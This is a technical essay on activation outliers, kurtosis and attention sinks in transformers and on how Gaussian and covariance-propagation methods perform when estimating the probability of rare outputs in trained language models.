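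Removing the residual connections lowered accuracy moderately. The residual-free model averaged 43.5% on eight reasoning tasks, compared with 45.2% for the residual model trained with KL Shampoo. Guessing would score about 35%, so the residual-free model lost about a sixth of the improvement over guessing. The gap was larger at 730 million parameters, where the residual-free model scored 45.7% and the residual model 48.4%. Rounding weights and activations to 8 bits reversed the order of the smaller models, with the residual-free model at 42.9% and the residual model at 40.2%.

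### What a kurtosis of 23,142 measures

Ji and colleagues plot one histogram per layer, pooling coordinates and tokens. In the AdamW model, the excess kurtosis was 73,998 at layer 8, 40,527 at layer 16 and 553 at layer 22. The first two figures could not come from a single token's 768 coordinates, because the kurtosis of a set of numbers cannot exceed how many numbers it contains. Massive activations could easily produce such figures. In texts of 512 tokens, a single value on the first token would give an excess kurtosis of about 74,000 if it supplied 43% of the layer's variance.

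RMSNorm greatly reduces the effect of such a value. If one coordinate of the first token accounts for that token's entire norm, RMSNorm limits it to $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$, and it adds only about 1.5 to the pooled kurtosis. Much of the large difference between the architectures may therefore disappear before the pre-activations are computed.

A model can have residual connections and still have only moderately heavy tails in some layers. Ji and colleagues also examined a public model with 0.6 billion parameters and standard residual connections. In its normalised activations just before attention, the excess kurtosis was 192 at layer 3, 14 at layer 17 and 2.3 at layer 26. In a related model, where each layer takes a learned mixture of all earlier layers' outputs instead of a plain running sum, the excess kurtosis was only 1.3 at layer 3 but 50 at layer 26. The two checkpoints also differ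 in their training, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the cause.

### Does the optimiser choose the coordinates?

An outlier dimension is a single coordinate of the residual stream with unusually large values. Such dimensions are surprising because a transformer's design gives almost no special role to individual coordinates. Every block reads the stream through one weight matrix and writes to it through another, so if we rotated the stream and adjusted all the matrices to match, the model would compute the same function. When some coordinates do have a special status, researchers say the stream has a privileged basis.

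Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, proposed a test for a privileged basis. They treat the coordinates of one token's vector as a sample, compute its kurtosis, and average over many tokens. If the model represents every feature by a random direction, the coordinates are sums of Gaussian numbers, so the excess kurtosis should be zero. A clearly positive value indicates a privileged basis.

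Their model, with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280, failed the test by a wide margin. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with values above 6 in magnitude. After a fixed random rotation, the same vectors had an excess kurtosis of almost exactly zero.

The Anthropic researchers first suspected that layer normalisation was the cause, because it treats coordinates individually in two minor ways. A version of the model without these features performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. The researchers also suspected rounding errors, because adding numbers of very different sizes loses precision, but rotating the finished model barely changed its loss.

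The most informative experiments trained models with rotations built in. In one, every block applied the same random rotation when reading from the stream and reversed it when writing. The stream's coordinates then had an excess kurtosis of about zero, but inside the blocks, after the rotation, the vectors were about as heavy-tailed as in the original model. In the other experiment, each block had its own rotation. The heavy tails almost disappeared there too, with slight traces in early layers. Both models matched the original's loss, so training doesn't need aligned outliers to work well.

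This left Adam as the most likely cause. Adam (AdamW is a variant) divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in the weight. Because Adam scales each weight's update separately, the result depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues do not claim to have proved that Adam is the cause, since they reached it by elimination.

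He et al. later tested the optimiser's effect directly by training models of about 130 million parameters with SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated set of directions computed from the gradients. SOAP greatly reduced outliers, as did a similar change to another optimiser. With ordinary Adam, lowering the learning rate and making the updates adapt less to each weight each reduced outliers too. A simple image classifier had smaller outliers with plain gradient descent than with Adam. These results and those for KL Shampoo are strong evidence that optimisers that adapt to each coordinate separately contribute to outliers.

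Ji and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They model Adam as changing every weight by the same amount, up or down, and KL Shampoo as moving the matrix equally in all its directions. If a matrix starts out orthogonal, the simplified Adam update can push it away from orthogonality about $\sqrt d$ times as fast as the simplified KL Shampoo update, or 28 times at a width of 768. But this bound covers only one step. Over 50,000 steps at their learning rates, even the slower drift could destroy orthogonality, so the bound doesn't guarantee good mixing at the end of training.

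Outlier-Safe Pre-Training is the largest test of the idea. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, Park and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid privileged bases, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. So the effect is not confined to short runs of small models.

### Changing normalisation

Normalisation also contributes to outliers. He et al. found them with every standard form of normalisation they tried, including one with no learned constants, so those constants are not the reason.

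He and colleagues then designed the Outlier Protected block, which removes the usual normalisation steps but keeps the residual connections. To compensate, it scales down each block's output and controls the size of the attention scores, usually by normalising the queries and keys. At 1.2 billion parameters, it matched the standard design's perplexity of 13.9. At 7 billion parameters, they could train for only 6 billion tokens. Their unevenness score, which is 1 when all coordinates have the same typical size, exceeded 600 on average in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the new one, while the two models had equal loss.

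A set of 125-million-parameter models shows how strongly the choices interact. The SOAP models in this table also used a higher learning rate and no dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training:

| Block | Optimiser | Unevenness score | Perplexity | Perplexity after 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.4 |
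| Gated attention | AdamW | 4.5 | 15.63 | 16.2 |
| Gated attention | AdamW, no dropout | 28.8 | 15.08 | 18.7 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.0 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.9 |

An equally weighted sum of 768 independent coordinates has about 640 effective terms at a score of 1.2 and 30 at a score of 25.6. The model with the score of 1.2 has residual connections and the lowest perplexity in the table, so preventing uneven coordinates doesn't require removing those connections or accepting worse performance.

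### Letting an attention head do nothing

The gated models in the table use a design that Bondarenko and colleagues proposed in 2023. They linked outliers to attention heads that learn to leave the residual stream unchanged. A gate lets the model switch off a head's output directly. Kaul and colleagues (2024) studied another remedy, adding 1 to the denominator of the attention softmax so that the weights can sum to less than one. They also proposed OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam, to address the optimiser's contribution to outliers.

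*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tested gates, normalisation and several training settings in 7-billion-parameter models, most of them trained on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio in these results is roughly the share of attention heads with an attention sink:

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
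| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| RMSNorm replaced by DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, dependent on the token's current vector | 10.1 | 6% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41% | 1,884 |
| Training loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 34% | 12,275 |

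An input-dependent gate removes nearly all the sinks along with the massive activations, which supports the view that heads use sinks to switch off. A fixed gate, which is the same for every input, leaves most sinks in place.

Sinks and massive activations can also be reduced separately. Extra normalisation removes most of the massive activations but keeps the sinks. Counting the loss only at later positions produces far fewer sinks, yet the largest activation is ten times higher. This is evidence against the idea that massive activations exist only to create sinks.

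DynamicTanh, which acts on each coordinate separately, did not worsen performance here, but a similar replacement considerably worsened the models that Qiu and colleagues trained. The two groups used different models and training recipes, and I don't think the evidence shows which result is typical.

These experiments measured the largest activation but not kurtosis. A maximum of 92 rules out massive activations by the usual criterion, but a distribution with that maximum can still have very heavy tails.

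### When outliers form, and what keeps them large

Massive activations are absent at the start of training and develop in a regular way. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed nine Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. In each layer, they measured the ratio $r$ of the largest activation to the median and fitted it with

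$$r(t) = A\,e^{-b\,x}\ln x + K, \qquad x = c\,t + t_0 ,$$

where $t$ is the training step and the other five letters are constants fitted separately for each layer. Across 188 layers, the curve accounted for 98.4% of the variation on average. In the first few and last few layers, the ratio peaked early and then declined. In the middle layers, it was still rising slowly when training ended. By then, the ratio had reached 83 in the smallest model and 3,200 in the largest.

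The fit describes the growth but does not explain it, and the ratio can be misleading. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* points out that the median also falls during training, so the ratio can keep rising while the massive activation itself shrinks.

In that study, weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, strongly affected activation size. When the researchers continued training a 51-million-parameter model from near its peak, typical activations kept growing without weight decay and fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would halve the peak. In the 7-billion-parameter results, removing weight decay also increased the largest activation, roughly tripling it.

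Adam seems to sustain the large coordinates against this shrinkage. In Pythia 410M, the raw gradient would enlarge the relevant weights by a fraction of about 0.0001 per unit of learning rate, while weight decay shrinks them by 0.01. But Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which magnifies small, persistent gradients. After that division, the growth from the gradient exceeds 0.01 for the large coordinates and stays near zero for random ones. This is more direct evidence of Adam's role than the process of elimination in the 2023 study.

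Which coordinates become large depends mostly on chance. Three Pythia 410M models trained with different random seeds had no top-three coordinates in common. In one model, the largest coordinates emerged by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained the largest until the end of training.

### Artefact or function?

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* argues that massive activations are an artefact of design choices, because several changes remove them without measurable harm to language modelling. The rotated models and the Outlier Protected block support the same conclusion.

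There is also good evidence that massive activations serve a function in the models that have them. Sun et al. and Owen et al. found that setting them to zero ruins some trained models. In the life-cycle study, a massive activation grew back when the researchers removed it and continued training. During the phase of decline, one that they had enlarged shrank again.

One proposed function of the large coordinates is to protect the sink token from very large gradients during training. Many later tokens attend to the sink token, so their gradients accumulate there. During backpropagation, RMSNorm divides the gradient by the vector's root mean square, so large coordinates make the gradient smaller. When the researchers removed these coordinates one at a time, the gradient changed almost exactly in inverse proportion to the root mean square, as this account predicts.

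However, the protection depends on the length of the whole vector. In the 51-million-parameter model, removing the largest coordinate changed that length by only about 5%. The model's response during further training also depended on length. It removed 73% of the excess when one coordinate had been enlarged, and 71% when the top 16 had been enlarged together to the same total length. These tests used a small model with many fairly large coordinates, and the result may differ in bigger models where a few coordinates are far larger than the rest.

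The two views are compatible if we separate the functions that massive activations serve from how a model implements them. Attention heads need a way to do nothing, and a long vector on the sink token may stabilise training. Massive activations serve both functions in a standard transformer, but a gate can take over the first, and in principle a long vector with evenly sized coordinates could serve the second. Adam would then help explain why the length is concentrated in a few coordinates. The DynamicTanh model fits this picture because it still used the first token as a sink, but without very large values.

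I find this more convincing than either view alone, but I'm not sure that preventing outliers is harmless. The experiments measured perplexity and accuracy on standard tasks, which are poor measures of rare behaviour. Except for Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, they also used far less training data than current models do.

### What low kurtosis leaves open

The experiments use three different measures, and each can reach its ideal value while the activations remain far from jointly Gaussian.

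The score from He and colleagues does not depend on the shape of each coordinate's distribution. If every coordinate were zero on 98% of inputs and $\pm 10$ on the rest, as in the first section's example, the score would be a perfect 1 even though each coordinate would have an excess kurtosis of 47.

The privileged-basis test uses the coordinates of one token at a time. Suppose a layer represents a single feature by a random direction, and the feature is strong on one token in 100 and weak on the others. Every token's vector is a multiple of that direction, so its coordinates look Gaussian and the layer passes the test. But a neuron that reads along that direction still receives an input that is extremely heavy-tailed across tokens. Elhage and colleagues note that an excess kurtosis of zero does not prove that the basis is unprivileged. In their model with one shared rotation, the stream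 looked Gaussian even though the blocks worked with heavy-tailed vectors.

The identity from He and colleagues, described earlier, implies that the non-Gaussianity can move into the correlations between coordinates. If a new optimiser lowers the unevenness score but leaves a layer's vectors just as similar for different inputs, these correlations must increase. He and colleagues find that the link between outliers and similarity depends on whether the optimiser treats coordinates separately, which suggests that this sometimes happens.

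The residual-free models provide the strongest evidence of Gaussian activations. Ji and colleagues report an excess kurtosis of 0.01 and an entropy close to that of a Gaussian with the same variance, which only a nearly Gaussian distribution can have. But both measurements describe individual values, so they don't show whether sums of those values are Gaussian. In the earlier example of 4,096 weakly correlated terms, each term had an excess kurtosis below 0.01, but their sum had an excess kurtosis of about 91.

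A trained model probably contains such sums wherever a neuron has learned to detect a feature that many of its inputs share. The first lemma doesn't apply to these sums because it assumes independent inputs. Ji and colleagues did not measure the kurtosis of pre-activations along the directions that trained neurons use, so their results don't show whether covariance propagation would work better in a residual-free model.

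## How wrong are Gaussian estimates of a trained model's behaviour?

Researchers have found that Gaussian estimates of a trained network's averages can be accurate to within about 1% in a small image classifier, but that estimates of rare outputs can be almost useless in small language models. Both can be true because an error in the shape of a distribution affects averages far less than tails.

### Averages and tails

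Suppose someone models a pre-activation as Gaussian when it really follows a logistic distribution, or a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. Both shapes resemble fits to real activations. If all three distributions have mean zero and variance 1, they compare as follows:

| Distribution | Average ReLU output | Chance of exceeding 2 | Chance of exceeding 3 | Chance of exceeding 6 |
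|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.399 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 1 in a billion |
| Logistic | 0.382 | 2.6% | 0.43% | 2 in 100,000 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.368 | 2.5% | 0.59% | 3 in 10,000 |

The Gaussian model overestimates the average ReLU output by 4% for the logistic distribution and 9% for the t-distribution. Its tail probability is nearly right at two standard deviations, but at three it is too low by a factor of three or four. At six, it is too low by a factor of about 19,000 for the logistic distribution and 290,000 for the t-distribution.

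### A test on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton tested a Gaussian tail estimate on three transformer language models, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. Each model gives every token in its 48,262-token vocabulary a score, called a logit, and here it always output the token with the highest logit. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token on random inputs.

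Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random input, each 21 to 34 tokens long. They included hexadecimal digits, capitalised pieces of Python names, English words, Spanish words, and capital letters following "He screamed" or "She screamed". Another kind paired letters with matching words, as in "A for American R for Return", and ended where a word matching a random letter would come next. Apart from fixed parts like these, they drew each token independently.

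To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The rarest targets appeared only about five times, so their measured probabilities are uncertain by almost half, but this uncertainty is small compared with the errors of the methods.

Each method had a budget of about 65,536 runs of the model, so few that plain sampling would almost never produce most of the targets. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, the loss was

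$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1 .$$

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimated and true probabilities. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, so underestimating a risk gives a higher loss than overestimating it by the same factor.

Wu and Hilton's baseline was the best constant guess, which gives every target the same probability. They treated it as the performance of plain sampling. Because some methods often returned zero, they adjusted each method's estimates with a simple fitted curve before scoring them. They scored each token with a curve fitted to the other tokens, to avoid rewarding overfitting.

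### Gaussian Logit Difference

The simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference, records the target token's logit minus the highest logit on each sampled input. The model outputs the target when this difference reaches zero. The method fits a Gaussian to the differences, using their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\mu$ is −12 and $\sigma$ is 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated probability of the target is about one in a billion.

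In practice, Wu and Hilton used the formula

$$\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a\,\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}\right)^2 + b\right] + c ,$$

which falls off like a Gaussian density. They chose the constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\epsilon$ to minimise the loss across the targets for each kind of input. The method therefore had more help than a Gaussian estimate would have in real use, where nobody knows the true probabilities.

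### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

The second method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, assumes independence but no particular shape. It works on the vector that the model multiplies by its last matrix to get the logits:

1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs and record this vector each time.
2. Shift and rescale the vectors so that all their coordinates have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
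3. Find the shortest vector that would make the target token the output, and take its direction.
4. Split every recorded vector into a part along this direction and a remainder. Because of step 2, the two parts are uncorrelated.
5. Combine the first part of each vector with the remainder of every other vector, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these that produce the target token.

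For any given remainder, the first parts that produce the target lie in a single interval, so the method can sort the first parts and quickly count the ones in that interval without building all the artificial vectors.

Step 5 is valid only if the two parts are independent. Neither part has to be Gaussian, because the step reuses values the model produced, including any heavy tails. The Gaussian model has a small role in step 3, since the shortest vector would be the most likely way to get the target if the vectors were Gaussian. If the parts were independent, a poor choice of direction would make the estimate noisier but not biased.

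The gain over plain sampling comes from splitting one very rare event into two less rare ones. A one-in-a-billion output might need a one-in-32,000 value of the first part and a one-in-32,000 remainder, each of which appears about twice in 65,536 samples. The gain shrinks if one part matters more than the other. For two Gaussian parts, Wu and Hilton calculate that the required number of samples rises from $p^{-1/2}$ to about $p^{-5/9}$ if one part counts twice as much as the other, or from 32,000 to 100,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If only one part matters, the method needs a billion samples, the same as plain sampling.

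The estimate can be badly wrong when the parts are uncorrelated but still dependent. Suppose both parts are enormous on the same 1 in 10,000 inputs, with independent random signs. They are uncorrelated, but both are enormous and positive on 1 input in 40,000. Recombining them at random gives 1 in 400 million, which is 10,000 times too low.

### Importance sampling

The other two methods search for inputs that produce the target. Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the target more common, then corrects for the change by counting each success as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1, where $p(x)$ is the input's probability under the original distribution and $q(x)$ is its probability under the new one.

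Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit. It makes tokens with higher estimates more likely, but still draws each position independently. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high logit, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

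### The Gaussian method barely beat a constant guess

The first three columns of results show the average loss over the eight kinds of input. The last column shows the factor by which an estimate was typically off, calculated from a second measure that Wu and Hilton reported, the squared error of the logarithm.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error factor, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
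| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 |

The Gaussian method's loss was only 3% to 5% lower than that of a constant guess, even with its fitted constants. In two of the 24 combinations of model and input, it did worse than the constant guess. Quadratic Logit Decomposition reduced the loss by 18% to 32%, but its advantage shrank in the deeper models and varied a lot between inputs. In the four-layer model, it cut the loss from 2.70 to 1.57 on English words, but only from 2.48 to 2.43 on hexadecimal digits, where the Gaussian method did better.

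Both importance sampling methods had lower average losses but used more computation. They need a new set of samples for every target token, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition reuses one set for all 256. Importance sampling also depends on finding inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Partly for this reason, Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for inputs.

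### Did heavy tails cause the failure?

The shape of the tail must differ greatly between tokens, in ways that the mean and standard deviation do not capture. If the tails were equally heavy for every token, the fitted constants could correct the shared error. For example, suppose every token's logit difference had a logistic distribution. Each probability would then depend only on the ratio of $\mu$ to $\sigma$, and the fitted formula could match it to within a factor of about 1.4 from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$. The loss would be below 0.1, whereas the actual loss was about 2.4 to 2.5.

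Wu and Hilton did not test whether outliers cause these differences, since they neither measured outliers in their models nor repeated the estimates with outliers removed. Massive activations seem unlikely to be a direct cause, because they usually occur on the first token and the estimates use activations at the last position. Outlier dimensions that follow word frequency are a more plausible cause, since they act just before the model computes its logits.

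The failure could also have happened without any outliers. The highest logit is the maximum of 48,262 numbers, not a weighted sum. Even if all the logits were jointly Gaussian, the difference between the target's logit and the maximum would generally not be Gaussian, because the competing token with the highest logit varies from input to input.

The inputs may matter too. For the pattern of letters and words, the right answer depends on one random letter. If a token is a plausible answer for only one letter, the overall standard deviation mostly reflects differences between letters, so it is a poor guide to how often the token ranks first when that letter comes up.

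There is better evidence about independence than about tail shape. When Wu and Hilton gave Quadratic Logit Decomposition many more samples, its loss fell but then levelled off above that of importance sampling. They conclude that the independence assumption is poor, because enough samples would have removed the error from an uneven split. Covariance propagation makes the same assumption, because a multivariate Gaussian model treats any two uncorrelated parts of a vector as independent, and it also assumes Gaussian tails.

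The experiment was also easier than a real application in two ways, so a Gaussian estimate would probably be worse on real text. First, the Gaussian method used the mean and standard deviation from real runs of the model, which avoided the errors that build up when covariance propagation passes estimates from layer to layer. Second, most input tokens were independent, whereas ordinary text has topics and styles that affect many tokens at once.

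### Small noise around a single image

Covariance propagation has done much better on trained image classifiers. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, tested it on a small handwritten-digit classifier with four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and one output logit for each of the ten digits. They added Gaussian noise with a random covariance to a test image, estimated the mean and variance of each logit, and compared the estimates with 75,000 samples. They repeated this 200 times.

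For each of the ten logits, the sampled mean was on average between 0.999 and 1.001 times the estimate, and the sampled variance was between 1.001 and 1.009 times the estimate. In random networks, the same method gave variance ratios between 1.007 and 1.016, so training did not visibly reduce its accuracy. An earlier method that simplifies the network before propagating the noise was far less accurate, with variance ratios between 1.38 and 1.73 on the trained network.

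This is good evidence that covariance propagation can work on trained weights, but the test used noise around one image at a time. A network is nearly linear within a small enough region, and a linear function of Gaussian noise is exactly Gaussian, so the accuracy of a Gaussian estimate there depends little on the central limit theorem.

The gated feed-forward blocks that create massive activations roughly square their input's component along one direction, so the size of the noise matters a lot. The square of a Gaussian variable has an excess kurtosis of 12 if the variable's mean is zero, but only 0.12 if its mean is ten times its standard deviation. The outputs of these blocks could therefore look nearly Gaussian under small noise around one sentence but have extremely heavy tails across a collection of texts.

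Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derive exact formulas for the means and covariances that several common nonlinear functions produce from Gaussian inputs, including in layers with residual connections. They prove that when the noise is small and the nonlinear functions are sufficiently smooth, the error shrinks with the fourth power of the noise's standard deviation. Halving the noise therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 16, compared with 4 for a method that approximates the whole network as linear.

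The theorem measures error by comparing averages of smooth functions of the output. A tail probability is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. That function is not smooth, so the theorem gives no guarantee about rare events.

Kuang and Lin also ran 108 tests, with three noise levels for each of 36 networks, some random and some trained. At the highest noise level, the median error of linearisation was about 340 times that of their method. But they measured error against a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance, so a small error means that the estimated mean and variance were accurate, not that the true output was Gaussian.

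Kuang and Lin's trained networks are also a poor guide to language models. They have three inputs and one output, and were trained to fit ten random points. The learning rate was so low that many weights probably stayed fairly close to their random starting values.

An example from the same paper shows that a Gaussian estimate can also be too high. A hidden neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean and variance are both 1. A second neuron switches on only if the first exceeds 3, which never happens, but the Gaussian model gives this a probability of 2.3%. Heavy tails usually make a Gaussian estimate too low far from the mean, while a hard upper limit on the activation makes it too high.

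### A whole class of inputs

Describing a whole class of inputs by one mean and covariance is a more demanding test than adding noise to a single example. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) ran the class-level test on small trained classifiers in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*.

In one experiment, Fischer and colleagues drew pairs of numbers as inputs from four Gaussian clusters at the corners of a square. Opposite corners belonged to the same class, so no straight line could separate the two classes. They propagated a separate Gaussian for each cluster through the network and added the results to predict the distribution of its output. They then compared this prediction with real outputs from 50 random and 50 trained networks.

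The errors were larger in the trained networks but still modest, and they grew slightly with depth. The trained networks classified 97.0% of inputs correctly, close to the best possible 97.5%, so the method worked on networks that had learned the task. But each cluster of inputs was exactly Gaussian, and the inputs had only two coordinates.

In the same study's experiments on images of handwritten digits, means and covariances captured most of the processing in the internal layers, while the first layer also extracted higher-order patterns from the pixels. This is encouraging for estimates of average performance. Fischer and colleagues trained their networks to minimise squared error, whose average depends only on the mean and variance of the outputs in each class. An estimate of the output distribution that gets those two right will predict the average loss correctly even if its tails are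 badly wrong.

They also derive sufficient, but not necessary, conditions under which a wide trained network should stay close to Gaussian. Individual weights remain small, of order one over the square root of the width, and the weight vectors of different neurons pick out nearly uncorrelated parts of the previous layer's activity. A super weight violates the first condition because it dominates a sum by itself, so these results give little reason to expect Gaussian behaviour in language models that have super weights.

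### The missing test on language models

The main gap in the evidence is that no published study appears to have run covariance or cumulant propagation through a trained language model over a distribution of texts and compared the result with sampling.

The closest experiment addresses a different question, because it kept the text fixed and treated some of the weights as uncertain. In *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on three tasks and put a Gaussian distribution around the trained feed-forward weights in its last four blocks. They then propagated this uncertainty to the output by approximating each nonlinear function as linear. For comparison, they averaged predictions over 50 random draws of the weights, and also tried a single linear approximation of the whole network as a function of its weights.

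| Task | Layer-by-layer Gaussian | 50 samples | Whole network linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 62.2% | 60.6% | 67.8% |
| Same word, same meaning? (WiC) | 50.0% | 51.1% | 63.0% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 41.6% | 66.5% | 72.0% |

The results on these tasks are more mixed than Li and colleagues suggest when they say that their layer-by-layer method systematically outperforms sampling. It was slightly more accurate than sampling on the first task, slightly less accurate on the second and much less accurate on the third. They also scored each method on how much probability it gave to the right answer, with lower scores being better. Always giving both answers even odds would score 0.693. The layer-by-layer method scored 0.694 on the second task and 0.706 on the third. Sampling also did worse than even odds on the second task, scoring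 0.716.

The Gaussian assumption may not be the only cause of these failures, because the layer-by-layer method also assumes that a block's output is independent of the residual stream it joins. Li and colleagues call that assumption potentially harmful. The whole-network approximation, which doesn't treat each layer separately, had the highest accuracy on all three tasks. The layer-by-layer method doesn't fail on every transformer. On transformers that classify images, it stayed within one percentage point of sampling on five datasets.

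Attention is one obstacle to a direct test. Li and colleagues held the queries and keys fixed because the softmax that turns similarity scores into attention weights would not produce a near-Gaussian output. Kuang and Lin do not cover softmax in their exact formulas either, and describe this as an open problem.

Real text poses another problem for the cumulant methods that worked on random networks. These methods start from an input distribution with a known formula, but real text is available only as examples. Wu and colleagues list this and trained weights as key challenges.

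A full test would also require a very large covariance matrix. Attention combines information from different positions, so a complete Gaussian model needs the covariances between positions as well as within them. For 1,000 tokens and a residual stream 4,096 wide, each layer has about 4.1 million activations, and their covariance matrix has about 17 trillion entries. A practical test would have to use short texts or a small model, or leave out most of the covariances.

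After its experiments on small transformers, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned for now to a simpler case, MLPs with random weights, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. ARC compares its results on random networks to the "base case" of a proof by induction, and its goal is still to beat sampling on any trained network.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* contains small trained networks, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, that perform simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The researchers try to deduce each model's accuracy from its weights and compare the result with an estimate from sampling. Of the three models they describe in detail, they fully understand the smallest but not the largest.

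## Can the estimators be repaired?

Most of the individual failures have a plausible fix, but no published method appears to give accurate estimates of rare behaviour in a trained language model. Handling spike tokens separately would be simple and would probably deal with massive activations. Other heavy tails come from learned features that an estimator would first have to find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also doubts that any method modelling one layer at a time can work in general.

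### Handling spike tokens separately

A massive activation is nearly constant on spike tokens and absent elsewhere, so its extreme kurtosis comes from mixing two kinds of token. An estimator could keep one Gaussian for each kind, treat the massive activations as constants, and combine the two answers. If spike tokens make up a share $q$ of all tokens, the probability of any event is

$$P = (1-q)\,P_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,P_{\text{spike}} .$$

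Suppose one token in 100 is a spike token, and a neuron's pre-activation has mean −2 on ordinary tokens and 8 on spike tokens, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The overall mean is −1.9 and the overall variance is $1 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 10^2 = 1.99$. About half of that variance comes from the gap between the two means, but a single Gaussian spreads it over all tokens.

| Model of the pre-activation | Average ReLU output | Chance of exceeding 6 |
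|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian with the correct mean and variance | 0.058 | 1 in 93 million |
| One Gaussian for each kind of token | 0.088 | 1 in 102 |

The second row is exact because in this example the pre-activation is Gaussian within each kind. The single Gaussian underestimates the average by a third and the tail by a factor of about 900,000.

No published study appears to have tested this proposal on a language model. In earlier experiments, replacing massive activations with their averages left perplexity unchanged, which suggests that the constants would be adequate for ordinary predictions. The closest test of the estimator itself is by Fischer and colleagues, who gave each class of inputs its own Gaussian. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer's group even trained small classifiers this way, adjusting the weights to improve the estimate instead of the results on samples.

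The number of cases can grow quickly. For LLaMA2-13B, the estimator needs only a separate mean for the first position, but for LLaMA2-7B, a text of 1,000 tokens requires up to 1,000 cases, one for each place the first period or line break could fall. If 20 positions could each independently hold a spike token, as might happen in Mixtral, there are over a million combinations. The estimator also requires the frequency of each case, which is easy to find for the first token but hard to find for a spike triggered only by the rare or adversarial inputs that motivate the estimate.

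### Conditioning on a shared cause

Conditioning can also help when many terms are weakly correlated. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with logical formulas made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". A formula is true only if all its clauses are, and the task is to estimate how often random truth values make it true. A clause with three different variables is false one time in eight, so if the clauses were independent, a formula with $C$ clauses would be true with probability $(7/8)^C$.

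If most variables appear without "not", the clauses tend to be true together, because each is more likely to be true when many variables are. ARC's improved method fixes the number of true variables, treats the clauses as independent given that number, and then averages over it. For 100 variables and 200 clauses that never contain "not", the first method gives about $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$ and the improved method gives about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 800,000 times more. Most of the improved estimate comes from rare assignments in which about two thirds of the variables are true.

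A text's language or topic could play the same role in a network. In the earlier example of 4,096 weakly correlated terms, the sum had an excess kurtosis of about 91 because all the terms shared one rare feature. Once we know whether the feature is present, the sum is exactly Gaussian. But the feature has to be built into the estimator, and 30 independent features, each present or absent, would produce about a billion cases.

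A usable method would therefore have to merge cases as it goes. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes a general recipe called a "deduction–projection estimator". A deduction step carries out one step of the computation exactly. A projection step then simplifies the result so that it doesn't grow exponentially, keeping the information most likely to affect the rest of the computation.

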